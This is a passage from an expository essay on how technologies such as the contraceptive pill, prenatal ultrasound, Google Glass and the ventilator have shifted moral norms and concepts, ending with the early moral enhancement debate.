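An example with invented numbers shows how this could work. Three unmarried women in 1960 each have a desire of strength 5 to sleep with a boyfriend and a fear of pregnancy of strength 3. The pill removes that fear. The women differ only in how much chastity matters to them.

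| | Weight on chastity | Total against, before the pill | Total against, with the pill | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anneke | 7 | 10 | 7 | Abstains both times |
| Bep | 4 | 7 | 4 | Abstains, then stops abstaining |
| Corrie | 1 | 4 | 1 | Does not abstain either time |

Only Bep behaves differently, and she values chastity just as much as before. Anneke and Corrie represent the many Dutch people, strict and permissive, whose morals the pill did not change. Swierstra points out that the wish for sex without children is much older than the pill, and people in the Middle Ages made condoms out of pigs' bladders.

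A second step is needed before anyone's morality changes. If enough women openly do as Bep does, their neighbours may stop being shocked, and a girl who grows up among them may give chastity a weight of 2. Swierstra says less about this step, observing only that values once pushed to the margins gained acceptance. He is clear that nothing guaranteed the outcome. Priests and imams may defend a threatened norm. The pill could even leave a wife worse off if her husband rules the household, since she could no longer refuse sex by citing the risk of pregnancy.

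The pill may also have made some people's morality more genuine. Swierstra suggests that chastity could become a truly moral virtue only after the pill removed the fear of pregnancy. Before then, an observer could not have told whether Anneke abstained out of conviction or fear.

None of the three women became better or worse at noticing harm, feeling sympathy or reasoning, and as far as the history shows, the girl who grew up later had the same abilities. Most of the group's other cases also involve no change in ability. Prenatal tests, for example, made the birth of a disabled child less a matter of fate and more a matter of choice, so other people began to expect parents to justify it. Swierstra mentions brain stimulation and enhancement drugs as examples of "intimate" technologies, which come ever closer to people's bodies and minds, but he offers no evidence that they have altered anyone's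 moral abilities. His work strongly supports only the claim that technology changes norms.

The pill also shows how a sensible forecast can fail. Dutch doctors came to recommend it because they wanted fewer abortions. According to Keulartz and colleagues, drawing on Evert Ketting's work, unintended pregnancies became much rarer, but the number of abortions each year did not fall. Couples had come to think that they should have a child only when they had made room for it in their lives. They had once considered abortion only when they did not want the child at all, but now they considered it when the pregnancy was merely unplanned. For example, if unplanned pregnancies fell from 1,000 to 400 but the share of women seeking abortions rose from a fifth to a half, the number seeking abortions would remain 200.

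The historical figures are less clear than this, because abortion had been a crime and any count from before the pill must be partly guesswork. Changes in the law may also have encouraged some women to seek an abortion. Even so, the doctors had reasoned correctly from the morality of their time but had not allowed for the pill's effect on it.

### Arguments that return with every new technology

Public debate seldom prepares people for this kind of shift. In 2007 Swierstra and Arie Rip, a scholar of science and technology, examined the moral arguments about nanotechnology, which is engineering at the scale of millionths of a millimetre. They found that people had already made most of these arguments about earlier inventions.

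Promoters of a new technology usually begin with its benefits. An American official said in 2004 that nanotechnology could let the blind see and the deaf hear, and that trying to halt it would be unethical. Critics may doubt that the benefits will come or that they are worth the risks. They may also deny that the promised results are benefits at all, as many deaf people did when surgeons offered them hearing implants, because they had a language and culture of their own. Later the dispute moves to rights, to whether the poor will get their share, and to what sort of life is worth living. Promoters often dismiss this last topic as a matter of private opinion.

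Promoters and critics also argue about how new a technology is. Promoters announce a revolution to attract money. When critics reply that nobody knows what a revolution will bring, promoters say that nothing much is new, since soot has always contained tiny particles. That reply can backfire, because a critic who hears that breeders have always manipulated animals may conclude that people should have objected to some of the breeding.

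Another common argument is that people will get used to the technology. Opponents predict instead that it will corrupt people. Whether habituation counts in a technology's favour depends on how it comes about. The first railway passengers were frightened but calmed down after many harmless journeys, so their calm was some evidence that trains were safe. The headset company could truthfully tell the manager that she would get used to turning patients away, but she objects to getting used to it.

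Dutch law once allowed for habituation. Swierstra and Rip point out that the Embryo Act banned the creation of embryos for research but required a review after five years to see whether moral opinion had changed. The ban made the review less circular, because Dutch researchers would not have been creating such embryos in the meantime, and any change of opinion would have had to come from something other than the banned practice.

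Swierstra complains that promoters and critics of an invention both judge it by current morality. Promoters say that it will serve existing values such as health, while critics say that it threatens existing values. Hardly anyone applauds a moral innovation as people applaud a technical one. But it is hard to see what other standard promoters and critics could use. When Swierstra writes that technology can lead to better morals, for instance by widening the circle of beings whose interests count, he also relies on values that he and his readers already hold. His complaint is fairer as a criticism of people who assume that these values could not be improved.

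### Techno-moral scenarios

Dewey used the phrase "dramatic rehearsal" for imagining several futures, with their characters and conflicts, before choosing among them. Keulartz and colleagues made this one of the main tasks of their ethics, along with helping people with deeply different values to live side by side. Planners already wrote scenarios, but 4TU, the federation of Dutch universities of technology, listed three faults in them on a project page: the scenarios relied on technologists, who covered moral matters haphazardly; they left out disputes; and they were written as though technology could not affect moral beliefs.

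Swierstra, Dirk Stemerding and Marianne Boenink offered a remedy in *Exploring techno-moral change* (2009). They used the recurring arguments as a kind of grammar for generating the controversies an invention might provoke, and tested it on an imaginary pill against obesity. A scenario in this style could follow the steps below, which also draw on questions Swierstra recommended in 2015. The details about the pill are only illustrative.

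1. Describe the present practice and its norms. Doctors advise their patients to eat less and exercise, and many people admire restraint at the table.
2. Introduce the invention, and ask what it lets people do, whose interests it brings into view or hides, and who becomes responsible for what. If a pill can make anyone slim, other people may start to blame those who refuse it.
3. Write the controversy with the help of the recurring arguments. A manufacturer promises less diabetes, a doctor asks about side effects, a trade unionist asks who will pay, and a priest says that people ought to master their appetites.
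4. Work out several ways in which the dispute might end, and check each against what is known about technology and human behaviour. In one version insurers charge refusers more and people stop regarding moderation as a virtue. In another, campaigners win legal protection for fat people, and doctors prescribe the pill only to the sick.
5. Use the morality at the end of each version as the background for the next dispute, and give all the versions to the public to discuss.

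The first two steps overlap in practice, because people cannot describe norms they have never noticed. Swierstra cites work by Clemens Driessen and Michiel Korthals on plans for multi-storey pig farms and lab-grown meat. These proposals led people to spell out what they valued or disliked in ordinary pig farming and meat-eating.

*Anticipating the Interaction between Technology and Morality* (Boenink, Swierstra and Stemerding, 2010) presented a scenario about medical nanotechnology and the rules for experiments on human beings. The method later reached companies. Lange describes using such stories with product and engineering teams, who act out roles and then discuss them.

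Swierstra says that scenarios are not predictions, because the outcome depends partly on how people choose to respond. This is reasonable, but it makes a poor scenario hard to recognise. A writer in 1960 who foresaw the pill's effect on attitudes to unplanned pregnancy would have helped the doctors. A writer who wrongly foresaw the opposite effect might also have helped, if the doctors had then started watching for changes. Effective weight-loss drugs are now widely used, so researchers could compare the imagined obesity pill with real drugs.

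Stories have a limitation when the technology they describe would alter a moral capacity. Readers can follow a character who wears the headset and hear her explain why she is content, but they keep their own concern for patients. That concern helps them see what she has stopped seeing, but it also means they rehearse her reasons without feeling their force as she does.

### Whether moral change implies relativism

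Swierstra insists that people can acknowledge technomoral change without becoming relativists "in any serious sense". He mentions Kant's fear that if morality could change, a person might rightly be condemned today for doing what was a duty yesterday. Many of the group's examples do not support this fear. The Dutch doctors, for instance, may have been right both to discourage unreliable contraceptives and to recommend the pill later.

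Chastity is a harder case because the Dutch of 1955 and their grandchildren disagree about more than how reliable contraceptives are. Here Swierstra warns against both "moral presentism", which favours present morals just because they are present, and "moral futurism", which favours future ones just because they are future. He also rejects the search for timeless principles. He argues that people can learn by seeking out moralities that conflict with theirs and using them to question their own prejudices. He calls this task "coping" and compares it to living with an adolescent child, where parents keep renegotiating instead of deciding once and for all.

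The comparison also helps his opponents. A mother who renegotiates her son's bedtime wants him to be healthy and to grow up, so she can tell a good arrangement from one she accepted because she was tired of arguing. Some decisions about technology, such as whether to have an operation that permanently alters the brain, cannot be renegotiated. Encountering an unfamiliar morality may also make people question their own, but it does not give them a way to decide which of the two to keep.

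Radder (2004), in *Pragmatism, Ethics, and Technology*, raised a similar difficulty in an essay on an earlier book that the Dutch group had edited. Some contributors had rejected universal moral claims along with the idea that morality has unshakeable foundations. Radder replied that these are separate matters. The book itself made universal claims, for example that all animals deserve serious moral consideration, and someone can assert this while admitting that she may be wrong. He also distinguished the force of a norm from its acceptance. A norm can bind people who reject it, and a norm that everyone accepts can still be wrong. He noted too that the group recommended experimenting with new moral concepts and practices but ruled out certain experiments, such as those that would turn children into commodities, and had to have some reason for doing so.

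Keulartz, Korthals and colleagues (2004) replied the same year, in *Pragmatism in Progress*, that they opposed only "universalism-from-above", in which philosophers lay down norms for everyone without looking at the facts. They defended a universalism from below, in which one begins with norms that work in a particular place and asks how widely they could apply. For example, Scottish fishing communities might manage their salmon themselves, and this might not work in the Pacific, but people in both places could agree to preserve salmon for later generations. Norms that many countries already share and have written into treaties then put pressure on undecided countries. The group did not expect everyone to agree in the end.

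This reply shows that pragmatists can make universal claims. They also accepted Radder's distinction, since they separated the claim that people share a norm from the claim that they should. Their treaties are evidence only for the first claim. If every hospital manager in the world wore the headset and their international association then adopted a weight of 2, the norm would have come from below and spread to all of them. But their agreement would be little evidence that they should share the norm, because the same device would have produced that agreement in each of them.

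### Learning and adaptation

Swierstra hopes that societies will develop "moral resilience", an attitude that is both robust and flexible, and that they will engage in techno-moral learning. People adapt when their norms come to fit a new situation. Calling this learning implies that they have also come to see something they had missed, or to treat each other better. Judging whether they have requires a standard, though not an eternal one. Resilience does not supply that standard, because people who want to be both robust and flexible still have to decide which norms to hold on to.

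Keulartz and colleagues did have a standard for morality, which was whether people can live together peacefully and cooperate fruitfully, and they required that everyone affected have a say. This is more useful than the talk of coping. The managers with headsets may get on well with each other, but the patients they turn away are also affected, and have not worn the device. If the managers have to answer the patients' complaints, their new norm is tested by more than their own reduced concern. There is more reason to call a change learning if it survives such objections than if it only pleases the people it has changed.

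By this test, the punishment of marital rape looks like learning, because the earlier law had ignored the objections of the people it harmed most. The change in attitudes to abortion is less clear. Keulartz and colleagues describe meetings at which American opponents and defenders of abortion found that both sides wanted fewer unwanted pregnancies and could agree to teach young people to resist pressure to have sex early. They cooperated without settling which side was right, so successful cooperation alone does not show that anyone has learnt a moral truth. Later philosophers have proposed more exact criteria of moral progress.

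The test also depends on people still being able to object. If the hospital gave its patients a drug that made them content to be turned away, patients and managers would live together in peace. Swierstra knows the old fear that technology might make people happy slaves, but he says readers have no reason to be concerned about its influence on morality. His evidence comes from societies where critics of the pill and women who wanted more than it gave them kept their ability to complain and often used it. It does not show what would happen if a technology weakened that ability.

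A similar difficulty arises in deciding which effects deserve attention. Radder had objected to the group's view that devices have norms built into them, arguing that the moral significance of the pill depends on the society that uses it. Keulartz and colleagues agreed that context matters, and concluded that people decide when a device has made a relevant change in their behaviour or values. This is harmless for a speed bump, since drivers can judge its effects with the same concern for children they had before it was built. But after a year with the headset, the manager might decide that it had made no relevant change in her. She could learn from hospital records that she now turns away patients she would once have admitted, but she would have to care about those patients to see why the records mattered.

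## How technologies alter moral perception and concepts, 2006 to 2026

The Dutch pragmatists showed that norms often shift after a new device arrives, but said less about how the device causes the shift. From 2006 onwards, other philosophers, many of them also Dutch, tried to describe that process by asking what a device makes visible to its users, what it allows them to do, and which words they then need to argue about it.

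### The ultrasound scan

Much of this work starts from the American philosopher Don Ihde, who held that people nearly always perceive and act through some device. Danaher and Sætra summarise the four relations he distinguished between people and technology. People can extend their bodies through a technology, as they do with spectacles. They can read information about the world from it, as with a thermometer. They can deal with it as though it were another being, or let it run unnoticed in the background.

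Peter-Paul Verbeek, of the University of Twente, developed this into a theory of technological mediation, which is how a technology shapes the way its users perceive the world and act in it. On his account, a device helps determine both what people encounter and what sort of people they are when they encounter it. In *Confronting the Moral Dimensions of Technology Through Mediation Theory*, Selinger retells Verbeek's example of a couch. The designer Sigrid Smits covered it in velour with a stitched pattern that appears only as the fabric wears, so owners see wear as an improvement and are more inclined to keep the couch. The effect depends on what people already value. Verbeek imagines one society that considers plastic worthless and throws away plastic coffee cups, and another that values plastic and keeps them.

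Verbeek's main moral example is the ultrasound scan that clinics offer to pregnant women. *Obstetric Ultrasound and the Technological Mediation of Morality* (Verbeek, 2008) describes Dutch practice at the time, when couples could have one scan at 10 to 12 weeks and another at 20. The early scan was used to date the pregnancy and estimate the risk of Down's syndrome from the thickness of a fold in the foetus's neck, usually together with a blood test. The later scan was used to check the whole body for defects while there was still time for an abortion, which Dutch law allowed under certain conditions until week 24.

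Verbeek argues that ultrasound leads parents to see a foetus as both a person and a patient. On the screen, an eleven-week foetus can look as large as a newborn and seems to float alone, as if it were already outside its mother. Once the parents know its sex they can call it by name, and many put the first print in the baby album. They also come to see the foetus as a patient, because software measures its body and doctors turn the measurements into risks. Parents who would once have discovered a defect at birth can now find out earlier and prevent the birth by ending the pregnancy.

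Because of prenatal scans, parents must now decide whether their child will be born. Refusing a scan is also a decision, and where most couples accept one, people may call refusal irresponsible. Even a couple who only want a due date may watch the practitioner's face for signs of bad news.

The early scan gave only a probability of Down's syndrome. To be certain, couples needed amniocentesis, in which a doctor draws fluid from the womb with a needle. Verbeek put the risk of causing a miscarriage at about 1 in 250. If 1,000 couples, each with a 1 in 500 risk of having a child with Down's syndrome, all chose amniocentesis, it would find about two affected foetuses and cause about four miscarriages, nearly all of healthy foetuses. Verbeek infers that many parents cared more about ruling out Down's syndrome than about the risk of losing a healthy child. Couples probably could not have formed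 that preference before the test was available. Blood tests that analyse the foetus's DNA have since made amniocentesis less common, but couples still have to decide whether to have a blood test.

The evidence that prenatal scanning changed what parents think of disability is thin. Verbeek cites a 2006 newspaper report that the 20-week scan seemed to lead to more abortions for lesser defects such as a harelip. That could happen without any change in how parents feel about harelips, because nobody will end a pregnancy over a harelip that doctors cannot detect before birth.

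Images of the foetus can also discourage abortion, and some legislators have relied on this. *Seeing, Feeling, Doing*, a paper in the Journal of Practical Ethics, examines laws that require a woman to have a scan, and the clinic to show her the images, before an abortion. It argues that these laws turn women into moral spectators and use their empathy to make them feel responsible for the foetus. The laws work only if the women already have that empathy, so an image can direct a woman's sympathy towards the foetus without making her a more sympathetic person.

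Verbeek says that ultrasound "constitutes" parents as decision-makers. In this example, the parents' role changes, but their capacity to make good decisions may be the same as before. Verbeek's theory gives little help in determining whether it has changed. Selinger observes that Verbeek developed the theory separately from cognitive science and behavioural economics, the fields that might measure such a change.

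### Google Glass and the meaning of privacy

In 2013 Google released Glass, glasses with a camera, a display and an internet connection, to selected users. For *Ethics from Within*, Kudina and Verbeek studied online discussions of the device to see what people took privacy to mean. Google had promised wearers control over their own data, but this did not protect the people around them, who could not tell whether they were being filmed.

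People worried about Google Glass on dates, in cinemas and in gym changing rooms, and some spoke of "the end of privacy as we know it". According to van de Poel and Kudina, these people began to connect privacy with more than control over one's information, including how people build an identity, whether others forget what they did, and "civil inattention", the courtesy by which strangers notice each other and then look away. For example, a man in a café who sits opposite a stranger wearing Glass cannot know whether it is switched off. If it is off, he has lost no privacy by the older definition, because nobody is collecting information about him, but he still loses the comfort of being left alone.

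Such comments are good evidence of the meanings people could put into words, but weaker evidence that anybody's view had changed, because the commenters chose to take part and nobody had asked them about privacy beforehand. Most had probably never worn the device. *Through Google Colored Glass(es)* (2020) cites a survey by the research firm Toluna in which 72 per cent of the public hated Glass because of its threat to privacy. The essay itself objects that Google could profit from data about people who merely came into a wearer's view. Boesel (2014), in *Google Glass Doesn't Erode Privacy. Human Behavior Does*, thought people blamed the device because that was easier than facing problems of power and privilege. If so, the discussions may have revealed an old disagreement about who may watch whom.

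A Dutch field study comes closer to showing how using a technology affects a value. In *A Modest Art*, Kamphof (2015) followed caregivers at three home-care organisations between 2010 and 2013 as they began working with motion sensors in the homes of frail elderly people. The sensors tracked when clients slept, ate and used the toilet, and the system alerted caregivers to changes. At first the caregivers were sure that privacy was at risk but could not say how. Their trainers told them they would come to see the advantages.

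Many of them came to like the system, but they kept worrying. They worked out rules as they went along. They ignored data on exactly where in the house a client was, except in an emergency. If a client's account of her night differed from the sensor data and the problem seemed minor, they let it pass, because she was entitled to her own view and did not have to tell them everything. They also found that the data could spare a client the shame of raising a problem such as diarrhoea. Kamphof found six meanings of privacy in their practice, including dignity, control over one's life and freedom from feeling watched.

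Kamphof interviewed five caregivers in depth and spoke to managers and trainers. The caregivers' concern for their clients apparently stayed the same, while their idea of what it required became more exact. But the caregivers were doing the watching, and they were redefining their clients' privacy, not their own. A client might still think that she should be the one to judge whether sensors belonged in her bathroom, however tactfully her caregivers handled the data.

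Kudina and Verbeek get around the Collingridge dilemma by studying such early responses, or "morality in the making". They call this a modest form of anticipation because it can alert designers to new concerns from what people already say and do, without forecasting values far in the future.

### Criticism without an outside

One objection is that the standards people form while living with a device may favour it. A company could release a product, wait for its users to redefine privacy, and cite the new definition in its own defence. *Glass Half Empty*, an essay in the UCLA Law Review, comes close to recommending that society let this happen. It argues that privacy law should lag behind technology, because writing, cameras and email would also have looked like threats to forgetting, and people's readiness to forgive can adapt. Verbeek (2013), in *Technology Design as Experimental Ethics*,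 acknowledges that ethics becomes complicated once philosophers blur the boundary between people and their devices.

His reply to the objection, in the ultrasound article, draws on Michel Foucault's late work on sexual ethics in ancient Greece and Rome.

1. Something always shapes the person who judges, whether it is desire, upbringing or technology, so nobody has the complete independence that the objector wants.
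2. The Greeks and Romans whom Foucault described neither suppressed sexual desire nor let it rule them. They trained themselves to handle it, and in doing so made themselves into people of a certain kind.
3. People can treat technology in the same way. Their freedom lies in how they relate to the things that shape them.
4. They gain distance from a device by using it deliberately. Foucault's word for this kind of self-training is "ascesis".

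Expectant parents could use an ultrasound scan only to learn the due date, or they could find out the risk of a disability to prepare for it, and refuse amniocentesis. They could also take every test, provided they had really chosen to, or decline the scan. Verbeek adds that older moral theories, such as Kant's and utilitarianism, can help them decide what sort of people to become. This makes his reply more convincing but less distinctive. Those theories are older than ultrasound, and a critic could use them to condemn a device altogether.

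He also mentions anaesthesia, which moralists and theologians once condemned but surgeons would now be wrong to withhold. He takes this to show that ethics develops together with technology. But the early critics presumably knew that pain was bad, so they share at least one standard with modern surgeons.

The reply works well for ultrasound because the scanner leaves the parents' concern for their child intact. The hospital manager is in a worse position because she would have to rely on whatever concern the headset had left her when examining her relation to it. She could practise a sort of ascesis, or self-discipline, by wearing it every other week and deciding whether to continue only in the weeks without it. Whether this would help depends on how quickly the headset's effects wear off, which an experiment could establish.

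### Six mechanisms

Ultrasound and Glass mainly change what people perceive. Danaher and Sætra treat this as one of six mechanisms by which technology changes morality, and they group the six under decisions, relations and perception.

Technology affects decisions by changing people's options. An alcohol interlock removes the option of driving drunk by keeping the car from starting, though only because somebody earlier had the option of installing one. New options can also take away excuses. Before mobile phones, people who missed a call while out had an excuse, but now they may have to explain themselves. Technology also changes how risky an option is. Danaher and Sætra cite estimates that effective contraception cut the yearly risk of an unwanted pregnancy from 85 per cent or more to under 5 per cent. Anonymous accounts have made it less risky to be rude, while camera phones have made it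 riskier for a girl from a strict religious community to break its rules among friends.

Three of the mechanisms concern relations. Technology makes new relationships possible, with distant strangers and perhaps with robots, and people then have to work out what they owe them. It also changes what people expect of each other within a relationship. Employers who could email their staff at any hour came to expect prompt replies, and some countries passed laws against this. Washing machines may have freed women for paid work and then led others to expect them to do it, though some scholars think the machines mainly raised standards of cleanliness, so that women did more washing.

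Technology also changes the balance of power. The sociologist Stephen Barley studied American car dealers, whose customers once knew little about prices and found it hard to walk away. Salespeople often lied to them and invented reasons to hurry. When customers could compare prices online and hang up the phone, the salespeople became more honest. The shift in power could explain this improvement even if their consciences had not changed.

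The last mechanism is perception, which covers new images, data and metaphors. Sætra's example is "robotomorphy", in which people used to robots start to think of human beings as robot-like. They may then regard any departure from machine-like reasoning as a fault to correct. Technology can also hide things, as when a drone operator misses what would be obvious to a soldier killing at close range.

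One change in moral attitudes can lead to another. Danaher and Sætra report Marina Adshade's argument that contraception helped to make unmarried motherhood respectable. In her account, it first made sex outside marriage more acceptable. Some of the people who then had sex outside marriage used no contraception, or it failed, and they had children. As these births became more common, the stigma attached to them weakened.

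The list classifies changes by how they come about, not by whether they change the person judging. The headset spares the manager distress when she turns patients away. Danaher and Sætra count psychological costs, so their scheme groups the headset with contraception. But contraception made an act less risky, whereas the headset makes the manager less troubled by the consequences of her decision.

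### Brain death and the work of concepts

In 2025, Hopster and colleagues offered what they called a friendly amendment to this list. Danaher and Sætra had treated the mechanical ventilator as a new option to keep a body functioning after its brain had stopped. Hopster and colleagues replied that the option alone did not settle what doctors might do with it, because people first had to decide what to call the patient.

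*Moral Uncertainty in Technomoral Change* (Nickel, Kudina and van de Poel, 2022) describes the uncertainty that arose after hospitals began to use ventilators in the early 1950s. Recordings made with a technique from the 1930s showed no electrical activity in the brains of some patients on ventilators. The neurologist C. Miller Fisher, who was describing such cases in 1955, said that "we had no language to describe them". In 1957 anaesthetists asked Pope Pius XII for guidance, and he told them that defining death was a task for doctors. One American newspaper concluded from his speech that doctors had the right to do everything possible to keep such a patient alive, while another concluded that they could withdraw treatment.

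Surgeons transplanted a kidney in 1954. At a symposium in 1966, they and other specialists failed to agree on whether to redefine death, and some warned against doing so merely to obtain organs. Surgeons transplanted a heart the following year. The Harvard committee that reported in 1968 discussed whether to give criteria for irreversible coma, for brain death or for death itself. Its chairman, Henry Beecher, was mainly concerned with how to treat patients who would never wake, while some members wanted criteria that would not hold back transplantation. Critics said the committee was too concerned with the supply of organs and gave too little thought to what death is.

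Hopster and colleagues call concepts "second-order mediators" because technology first changes people's options, relations and perceptions, and concepts then channel the moral effects of those changes. They distinguish three versions of this claim.

- **Weak:** concepts often channel moral change, but they need not. People may come to expect quick replies to messages without anyone putting the expectation into moral terms.
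- **Moderate:** every moral change involves a change in how people apply moral concepts such as "duty" or "permissible". The expectation of quick replies becomes a moral matter when it gives rise to a duty to reply.
- **Strong:** every moral change requires a new or altered concept. If people extend property norms to virtual worlds, for example, they may need a concept of "digital ownership".

The ventilator fits all three versions. Doctors used it to keep bodies functioning before they had agreed on whether they should, and this new practice might count as moral change under the weak version. When they asked whether their duty to preserve life covered such patients, they were testing how far the concept of duty extended, which fits the moderate version. The strong version requires a new concept, and "brain death" was one.

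But one case of moral change that involved a new concept cannot show that every moral change needs one. The Dutch doctors who began to recommend contraception when the pill arrived seem to have done so using concepts they already had. A defender of the strong version could reply that applying an old concept to a new pill slightly alters the concept. Any new application would then count as conceptual change, and the strong version would add little to the moderate one.

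Hopster and colleagues find the moderate version plausible but do not fully defend it. It is plausible partly by definition, since it counts a change as moral only once people apply moral concepts differently. It also leaves open which change came first. After a year with the headset, the manager calls more of her refusals "permissible", so her use of a moral concept has changed, as the moderate version requires. But the concept did not channel the change in her case, since she came to use the word more freely as a result of feeling less.

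Concepts can also keep moral views from changing. People who reserve the term "moral agent" for human beings have a reason to deny that status to robots, however capable the robots become. In other cases, people use a concept to claim a right to a new technology. After the first birth from in vitro fertilisation in 1978, advocates appealed to "reproductive autonomy" to argue for such a right, and several countries now protect it in law.

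In *Conceptual Disruption and the Ethics of Technology*, Hopster, Brey and colleagues (2023) define conceptual disruption as a challenge to a concept's meaning that may call for its revision. The challenge may come from a gap, where people have no suitable concept, or an overlap, where more than one seems to fit. Fisher's remark suggests a gap, but his patients could also be described as a case of overlap, since they were alive when judged by the heart and dead when judged by the brain. Hopster and colleagues accept that people may reasonably classify the same case differently.

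It also describes "misalignment", in which a concept seems to fit a new case and people apply it easily, but on reflection it does not express their values. This is the hardest problem to notice. Calling the manager's reduced concern "composure" might be an example.

### Unease and inquiry

Nickel and colleagues argue that moral uncertainty is the missing link in accounts of technomoral change. People are morally uncertain when they are unsure which values or concepts apply to their situation, or how. Swierstra's group had said that technology disrupts moral routines and that people then argue. But routines can change quietly, as they do when someone moves from the country to the city and gets used to it, and a technology that nobody has used yet can cause an uproar without disrupting any routine. Nickel and colleagues think people find moral uncertainty distressing, which leads them to moral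 inquiry, in which they look for an answer and try to get others to accept it.

One of their cases is the home pregnancy test of the late 1970s, which raised different questions for different people. One man recalled sniffing the object his wife had handed him, wrapped in a bow, before he realised she was pregnant. A laboratory practitioner wrote to a medical journal in 1976 to demand legal limits on such "potentially dangerous kits". Some women travelled to another town to buy the test because magazines and health officials associated it with promiscuity. Women had to decide what to do about a pregnancy that nobody else knew of, while doctors wondered what authority they still had.

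Nickel and colleagues distinguish uncertainty from mere conflict. When carmakers used software to cheat emissions tests, people were indignant but had no doubt that it was wrong. Their evidence comes from interviews, letters and oral histories, and their three cases (the pregnancy test, the pill and brain death) are all from medicine, which they admit is a narrow range. They suggest that social media may disrupt morality by preventing shared inquiry, since people split into groups that no longer talk to each other.

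Van de Poel and Kudina give a related account based on Dewey's idea of an "indeterminate situation", one that feels wrong before anybody can say what the problem is. In their example, Jane is very hungry and has four slices of bread to share with her brother Bob. She wants them all but believes in sharing. After some thought she decides that justice means giving according to need, and takes three, though van de Poel and Kudina add that she should have consulted Bob. They call the change value dynamism if she reinterprets justice only for this lunch, value adaptation if many people come to similar conclusions and the new interpretation spreads, and value emergence if a society that had no value of justice develops one because its members keep quarrelling over food.

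They treat Google Glass mainly as a case of value dynamism, because people reinterpreted privacy for a particular device. Their example of adaptation is the "right to be forgotten", which European law recognised in 2014 after cases such as that of a teacher who lost a job over an old photograph showing bottles of alcohol. Their example of emergence is sustainability, though they trace similar worries back to Plato.

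Van de Poel and Kudina think values can change without moral uncertainty. A clash between people's immediate reactions and their accepted values may be enough, and it may appear as open controversy between people who feel quite certain. This is compatible with the account by Nickel and colleagues, which explains disruption, because values can change without disruption.

Both accounts rely on somebody feeling that something is wrong. The manager's bad nights were such a feeling, and they might have led her to ask whether the hospital needed more beds. The headset lets her sleep. If it also took away her sense that anything was wrong, her standards could change without any inquiry. Van de Poel and Kudina partly answer this by holding that whether a solution works depends largely on the world and not just on how people feel about it. On that view, the headset would still have failed the patients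 who fared worse, whether or not she sensed that anything was wrong.

### Changed judges and changed circumstances

If a technology has altered a person's moral capacity, it should also affect her judgement in cases that don't involve the technology. Suppose a manager who uses a headset at work passes a road accident on her way home. If she is less moved than she would have been a year earlier, the device has changed her capacity, but if she is just as moved, it has probably changed only her behaviour at work. The same test would show whether a parent who has seen a scan has become more sympathetic in general.

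| What the technology does | Example | What changes directly | Does a capacity change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds or removes options | Alcohol interlock | Options | No |
| Changes the cost of acting | Contraception | Options | No, unless the cost removed is a moral feeling |
| Enables new relationships | Contact with distant strangers | Options and inputs | Perhaps, with practice |
| Changes expectations | Email at all hours | Demands on people | No |
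| Shifts power | Online car prices | Options and incentives | No |
| Changes perception | Ultrasound | Inputs | Perhaps, if the effect outlasts the image |
| Prompts a new concept | Ventilator and brain death | Vocabulary | Usually not |

Whether the uncertain entries count as changes in moral capacity depends on whether the effects last. Danaher and Sætra imagine a device that would let people feel the pain of animals. It gives the wearer information, but if she takes it off and still notices suffering she would once have overlooked, it has also changed her moral capacity. Contact with strangers might likewise train a person's imagination over the years. Neither Verbeek nor Danaher and Sætra measured lasting effects, so their examples mostly support the claim that technology changes norms.

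Vocabulary is harder to separate from ability. Fisher found the examination of his patients chaotic, whereas a doctor trained after 1968 had criteria for classifying them and so could, in a sense, notice more. But a colleague could have taught Fisher the criteria, and he could have disputed them. By contrast, explaining to the manager what she no longer feels would not restore the feeling.

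## Changing moral capacities on purpose: the debate since 2008

Since 2008, philosophers have argued about moral enhancement, the deliberate improvement of moral motives, judgement or conduct. They usually have in mind drugs, brain stimulation or genetic changes. Unlike ultrasound scanners or Google Glass, these treatments would be meant to change people's consciences.

### Weakening bad emotions

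Critics had often said that enhancement would help some people at others' expense. For example, someone who took a drug to become cleverer might beat her neighbours to the best jobs. In *Moral Enhancement*, Douglas (2008) replied that better motives would normally be good for the neighbours too. On his definition, a person morally enhances herself if she changes herself in a way that gives her reason to expect that her future motives, taken together, will be better than they would otherwise have been. He did not claim that she would always act better.

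Philosophers disagree about which motives are good, with some trusting reasoning and others sympathy. Douglas therefore proposed weakening "counter-moral emotions" that interfere with both, such as a strong aversion to certain racial groups and the impulse to violent aggression. Racial aversion can distort a person's reasoning about competing claims and stop her from sympathising with someone. *A Kantian ethics approach to moral bioenhancement* argues that even a follower of Kant could welcome weakening these emotions, because they can cloud moral reasoning.

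Douglas's *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation* (2011) added the case of James, a judge who grew up among racists. James knows that his emotional reactions still incline him to give African-American defendants harsher sentences, and a drug would reduce this bias. It is hard to see why he should not take it. But Douglas's original argument assumed that the treatment had no side effects and that the person chose it freely and for the best possible reasons, which removes most of the practical difficulties.

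Douglas considered one way better motives might backfire. Jack and Jim fish the same bay and have agreed to limit their catches. Jim is selfish and can tell what Jack will do. If Jack will overfish, Jim gets a payoff of 5 by keeping to the limit and 1 by breaking it, so he keeps to it. If Jack becomes someone who keeps his word, Jim gets 10 by keeping to the limit and 11 by breaking it, so he breaks it. With slightly different numbers, Jack's improvement would make Jim behave better, and Douglas saw no reason to expect more cheating overall.

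### Unfit for the future

Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu made a much bolder case in a 2008 paper and in their 2012 book *Unfit for the Future*. The paper's argument has five steps.

1. It is easier to do great harm than to do an equal amount of good.
2. Scientific progress, which drugs that improved thinking would speed up, increasingly allows small groups or single individuals to harm millions.
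3. In a population as large as humanity, a few people will want to do so unless people become much better morally.
4. Moral enhancement on that scale is not possible now and is unlikely to become so soon.
5. Faster scientific progress is therefore in one respect a bad thing until such enhancement exists.

Persson and Savulescu concluded that moral enhancement should be compulsory if anyone developed a safe and effective form of it. *Moral Hard-Wiring and Moral Enhancement* summarises their evolutionary argument that human morality prepares people badly for problems such as climate change and global inequality because it evolved to help small cooperative groups compete for resources. They did not expect biology alone to solve these problems, and also wanted cultural and social measures.

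The British philosopher John Harris usually defends enhancement, but he attacked this proposal. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010), he first disputed step 1. Persson and Savulescu had cited a gunman who killed 32 people at an American university within minutes, and said that people can almost never save so many in so short a time. Harris replied with the example of a passenger who stopped a man from blowing up an airliner carrying 290 people. He also pointed out that enhancement would reduce malevolence but not eliminate it, and Persson and Savulescu had themselves said that a very few malevolent people are enough for disaster.

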